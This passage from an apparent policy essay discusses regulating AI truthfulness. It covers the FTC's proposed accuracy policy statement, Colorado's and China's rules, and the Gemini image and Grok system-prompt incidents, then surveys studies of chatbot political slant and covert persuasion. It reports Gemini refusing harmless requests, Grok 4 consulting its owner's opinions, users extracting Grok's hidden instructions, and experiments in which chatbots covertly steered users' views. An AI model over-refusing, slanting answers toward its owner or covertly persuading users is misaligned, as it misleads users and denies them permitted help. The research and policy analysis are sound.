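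The theory rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters to the consumer's choices. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) describes the agency's argument that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC says consumers rely on this promise and accept more than 90% of AI outputs without checking them. On this reasoning, a company that secretly trains its system to pursue another objective misleads them.

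The theory does not cover ordinary errors such as "hallucinations", in which a model makes up a falsehood. These come from technical limits rather than design, so they are not deceptive by themselves. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing that its system puts other objectives ahead of what users would expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and more surprising objectives would require more prominent and persistent disclosure.

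Complying with a state law would be no excuse. The FTC's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state revised in May 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC objects that the law could make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems, which would give the companies a reason to alter outputs. The FTC says federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict.

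Colorado and the FTC show that having several evaluators does not necessarily make speakers freer. If both can impose penalties, a developer has to satisfy both. If the FTC is right about federal law, the national government can also remove a rival evaluator's power, and with it the protection of having more than one evaluator.

The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comment. The president had publicly ordered the statement, and the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in the agency's announcement that the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI. This supports the premise that people in power can control evaluators, in this case openly.

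On 31 August 2026, a month after comments closed, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, with no effective date. Even a final version would not be a binding rule. Policy statements are normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes, though they indicate what the agency may enforce.

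### Can the FTC enforce honesty without judging truth?

The FTC has a reasonable starting point. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of AI answers is a consumer protection issue because people use AI systems for medical, legal and financial advice. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) criticizes the proposal but agrees that a chatbot may deceive users if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest.

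In its most defensible form, the theory would have the FTC judge only whether a company had described its system's aims honestly, not what is true. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, reply that enforcement could not keep the two separate, because officials looking for deception would have to compare a company's stated ideology with its code and its system's outputs and decide whether they matched. Szóka and colleagues make the same point about promises of accuracy, which the FTC cannot police without policing accuracy itself. In 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant evaluating the news.

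The objection is strong, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose a company advertised that it never adjusted answers for political reasons, but used a system prompt instructing the model to deny a documented scandal. Investigators could establish the contradiction from the company's own records. They could not establish in the same way that a disputed answer about inequality broke a vague promise to be helpful, and the draft encourages cases of that kind. It mentions developers who correct for "historical injustices" or pursue "so-called 'equity'", and it concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

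The three digital rights groups argue that these examples single out one side of a political debate, and that a future commission could use the same authority against a model's treatment of climate science, vaccine safety or American history. Purnell and Thierer, from a free-market think tank, share the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state AI laws but likewise expect later administrations to use the power for their own ends. The libertarian Cato Institute also takes the FTC's concern about state laws seriously and urges the agency to use its own authority with restraint. The objection is harder to dismiss as partisan because groups with such different politics share it.

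Critics also doubt that consumers have the expectation the FTC relies on. Fentonmiller (2026) notes in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the draft identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. The digital rights groups say that the draft cites no survey or complaint data and that its footnotes show companies making different promises. xAI marketed its chatbot as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic described its chatbot as "safe, accurate, and secure".

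Both sets of comments rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court said that government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". The digital rights groups compare the policy to a hypothetical one for newspapers, under which an agency would find that papers implicitly promise the truth and then require any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or carry a disclaimer. Szóka and colleagues point out that a 1922 encyclopedia promised accuracy without political or religious prejudice. The theory depends on implied promises, which people also make, so a government could extend it from AI speech to human speech more directly than in the scenario in the 2021 paper.

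The digital rights groups have a separate objection to the disclosure option. US law generally lets the government require businesses to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", but the groups say this disclosure would force a company to declare that it had put ideology above accuracy. They would prefer companies to publish existing system prompts or standard technical summaries of their models. That seems better, because users could check what a company told its model to do without any official ruling on the answers. Publishing these documents would still not reveal a slant that came from training, and researchers disagree about how reliably system prompts control a model's behaviour.

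Like the paper's adjudicator, the FTC would judge deployed systems and threaten penalties. But it would examine what objective the company had built into the system, whereas an adjudicator applying the negligence test would disregard why a system made a statement. The FTC would therefore excuse a hallucinated voting deadline that an adjudicator might call negligent. It could in principle pursue a company whose system made only true statements, if the company had secretly designed the system to select those statements for an ideological purpose. The draft would require a company to disclose its own aims, but it has no equivalent of the caveat rule, which concerns admitting that a claim is uncertain.

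### Accuracy and political duties in China

China combines accuracy requirements with political ones in the same law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of what their systems generate. They also require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, so the state is both certifier and adjudicator. None of the American measures goes nearly as far, and US companies can challenge them in independent courts.

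In research published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. Training on the censored Chinese internet might explain part of the gap. But the difference between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the difference between asking in Chinese and asking in English, which suggests that developers' choices also played a part. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the 2023 rules from the effects of older censorship or companies' caution. A standard against negligent falsehoods would have caught some of the errors but none of the refusals, because a refusal contains no false statement.

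## Company control of what chatbots present as true

In most countries, the company that built a chatbot has the most control over its answers. The developer chooses the training data, writes the standing instructions and decides which answers count as mistakes, so in practice it both certifies and adjudicates its own system. A public truthfulness standard would take away some of that power, but it would also give large companies a new way to influence the rules their smaller rivals must meet. Limiting developers' control over answers can also strengthen large companies against those rivals, because complying with a standard strict enough to restrain a powerful developer may cost more than a new firm can pay.

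### Large companies and the cost of a standard

Evans and colleagues worry that proving compliance with a standard could be needlessly expensive. Regulations are slow to change, and established companies might lobby to keep this one demanding because the expense shuts out competitors. Companies could benefit from this kind of regulatory capture whatever the evaluators declare true, as long as certification stays expensive.

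Suppose certification costs $5 million per system. A company with 100 million users would pay five cents per user, while a start-up with 100,000 users would pay $50. The large company could profit from the standard even if it sincerely believed in it.

A standard might also be expensive to follow but easy to evade, and would then hurt honest developers most. One proposed remedy is to keep the expected penalty for evasion above the cost of compliance. If compliance cost $5 million and regulators caught one evader in ten, the fine would have to exceed $50 million. Many start-ups could not pay that, so the threat would work best against companies with a lot to lose.

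One of two ways the paper suggests to limit costs is to let private organisations do the certifying or adjudicating, since they may be more efficient than a government agency. But a certifier funded by developers' fees has a reason to pass their systems, and its biggest customers would probably be the incumbents. The paper also lists units inside large platform companies as possible evaluators. A company that ran an app store and sold its own chatbot could then certify its competitors' chatbots.

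The other suggestion is a regulatory market, an idea the paper takes from Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. The government sets mandatory standards and licenses private regulators to enforce them. Competition among the regulators should hold down costs, and government oversight should keep standards high. But if developers can choose their regulator, they may choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly took their securities to whichever rating agency offered the best grade.

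A government could prevent this by checking the regulators' work and withdrawing licences. That would be easy for voting deadlines, because officials could ask the chatbots the same questions again. For contested claims, officials would have to decide which rulings were right, which would make the government the evaluator, with power over every licensed regulator. A regulatory market is a reasonable way to reduce the cost of checking plain facts, but it offers little protection against political capture.

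### The "impartial" certificate

Evans and colleagues suggest a stricter "impartial" certificate for systems that largely avoid controversy. This would limit a developer's influence as well as a government's, since a company can't easily promote its politics through a system that produces little political content. Users who wanted opinions could knowingly choose a system certified to the weaker standard.

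Under a standard of not commenting on controversies, someone would still have to decide what is controversial, and a large developer could press for a definition that its own product already met. A company could also favour one side through the subjects its chatbot declined to discuss. It is unclear whether a chatbot that gives both sides of every dispute would meet the standard, since it would still be commenting on controversies.

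### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people. Within weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms and of non-white American founding fathers. Others complained that it refused requests for pictures of white people. Conservatives took this as evidence that Google had built its politics into the product.

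Google suspended the feature on 22 February. In a blog post the next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan said the company had tuned it to show a range of people when users asked for football players, for example. He said the tuning had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". Google began restoring the feature that August, with a newer image model.

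Nobody outside the company could inspect the tuning. Users found the problem because they already knew roughly what the pictures should look like. A truthfulness standard might have covered the pictures of soldiers if an evaluator treated a picture of a named historical group as a claim about that group. It would not have applied to the choice to vary the people in a picture of "a doctor", because that choice isn't false, whether or not one agrees with it.

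### Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to reveal an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without approval, and xAI removed the instruction.

On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require review of any changes and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

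Because xAI had published Grok's instructions, reporters could see in early July that the company had told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

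In its apology four days later, xAI instead blamed a change to code upstream of the bot. It said the change was active for 16 hours and had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. If that account is right, outsiders who read the published prompt saw a real change, but not the one that mattered most.

An owner's views can also influence a chatbot without any instruction to consult them. Users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, because the app displayed its searches. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company, and added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

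The *New York Times* used the published prompts to compare versions of Grok on 41 political questions. It reported in September 2025 that by 11 July the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. Musk, Grok's owner, promised to fix one answer he called idiotic, which gave misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. The next day's version gave low fertility rates instead.

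People can reasonably disagree about the biggest threat to a civilisation, so an evaluator could not fairly call either answer a negligent falsehood. The proposed standard would therefore not cover the clearest known case of an owner changing a chatbot's opinion.

Outside testing did reveal it. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar role for organisations that would try to get deployed systems to state falsehoods and then publish the results, as consumer groups do with other products. These testers would need no power to punish anyone, which makes them less attractive to capture than an adjudicator. They might still miss changes made by a careful company. The South African change was noticed because it appeared in unrelated conversations, and one that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

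### Measuring political slant

Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, argues that until there are better tools for defining and measuring ideological bias, technology executives will effectively decide the political direction of their models. Researchers have several ways to measure it. Take the question of whether the US should keep or abolish the death penalty. They can:

- show people different models' answers and ask which way each one leans;
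- ask a model to argue for abolition, ask it separately to argue for keeping the penalty, and compare how well it does each job;
- count whether an answer gives left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans rate the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, comparing anonymised answers head to head.

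Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. On average, the perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

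Asked the death penalty question, an Alibaba model answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and people rated it left-leaning. When the researchers prompted a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Across the study, such prompts reduced the perceived slant and made people more likely to trust the answers.

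*Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) describes the newspaper's test of 24 June 2026, in which models answered political questions in 30 words and a reporter scored the positions each answer included. OpenAI's model gave only one purely right-leaning answer, which was 3% of its total, so there must have been about 30 questions. The final column below gives left-only answers minus right-only answers.

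| Model or company | Left only | Right only | Both | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 |

Grok and Gemini had the same small difference between how often they took each side, but for different reasons. Gemini almost always gave both sides, while Grok usually took one side and happened to choose each nearly equally often. A user who asks Grok a single question is still likely to get a one-sided answer.

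Companies also test their own chatbots for political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 prompts that asked about each of 100 topics in five ways, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another AI model scored the answers for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias.

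Anthropic published a test the following month that used 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides, on 150 topics. A Claude model graded the responses and rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed on 94% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these figures don't describe what their users get today.

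### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the percentages having different denominators, so both could be correct. OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of all ChatGPT responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics, while the *Post*'s 80% is a share of answers to hot-button questions.

The tests also measure different things. Anthropic's pairs mostly show whether a model gives equal help to users who take opposite sides. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still favour abolition when asked what the country should do. That may be why Claude did so much better on Anthropic's test than on the *Post*'s. The 30-word limit probably mattered too, because it left little room for a second side. DeepSeek's models were near neutral in the 2025 ratings but gave left-only answers to 70% of the *Post*'s questions, though the newspaper may also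 have tested a newer version.

The wording of prompts can change how much political bias a test finds, even when the method stays the same. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) classified 88,110 responses from 11 models to many versions of their prompts and found that measures of bias were often unstable. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, exaggerated the bias of some models. Models trained to follow instructions still generally leaned further left than those without that training.

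Both companies relied on AI graders, although Harrison quotes Hall as saying that AI cannot yet accurately predict how users will perceive an answer. The companies also chose their own questions and definitions of bias. Anthropic released its prompts and method, so others can at least rerun the test with a different grader.

The two outside tests used different methods and were a year apart, but both found Google among the least slanted companies and OpenAI the most slanted. Their agreement is better evidence than any single score or a company's report on itself.

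### When balance and truthfulness conflict

People can agree on the facts about the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most, so a chatbot can present both sides without leaving out anything true. Other questions have answers that help one party. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk replied that this was "objectively false" and that he was working on it. To assess Grok's answer, an evaluator would need to check counts of attacks and deaths, and how researchers had classified each attacker. If the counts supported Grok, an answer treating the two sides as equal would be more balanced but less accurate.

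A slant score cannot distinguish between these situations. If the evidence favours the left's position on six of ten factual questions and the right's on four, a chatbot that answers all ten correctly shows a left lean of 20 points. Swapping in questions on which the right is correct could reverse the lean without changing how the chatbot answers any question. The 2024 experiment with truth-trained reward models raises a similar difficulty, since many of the statements it scored expressed values that facts could not settle.

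Hall accepts that people may see an incorrect answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. He suspects that even a tone of just reporting the facts may strike some users as biased, and says some facts or principles may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. A company that trained its chatbot only to score well with users would have a reason to soften true but unwelcome statements, as would a vendor trying to satisfy the US order on "woke AI".

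The caveat rule handles this better than a demand for balance, because a chatbot could still say which way the evidence points. But the developer could still decide which facts the chatbot mentions and which it mentions first.

### How much hidden slant moves opinion

That freedom matters more if users absorb a developer's slant without noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

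Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because these experiments assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot cannot force on its users.

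This is the most realistic evidence so far on whether a company could quietly change its users' politics, and it is fairly reassuring. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It found that models' default political lean had no measurable effect on people's opinions, although the models became much more persuasive when researchers told them to argue a side.

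Still, the field experiment covered one policy for eight weeks, and a large developer could influence many topics for years. The experiment also did not measure what happens when people ask a chatbot to help them make a decision. Even a small effect could change many people's views. If 100 million people used a chatbot and half of them disagreed with its owner about a policy, persuading 1% of that half would change 500,000 minds.

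In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of several choices, the agent was randomly assigned to favour one of two defensible options, which the specialists did not know. They followed the agent on 86% of these choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their analysis, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

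These participants had asked for help with a question on which the agent leaned one way, whereas the users in the eight-week study already had an opinion and came across the opposing arguments only in passing. The experiment was small and did not concern party politics. But the agent made the best honest case for each option, so an adjudicator checking the transcripts for negligent falsehoods would probably have found nothing to penalise.
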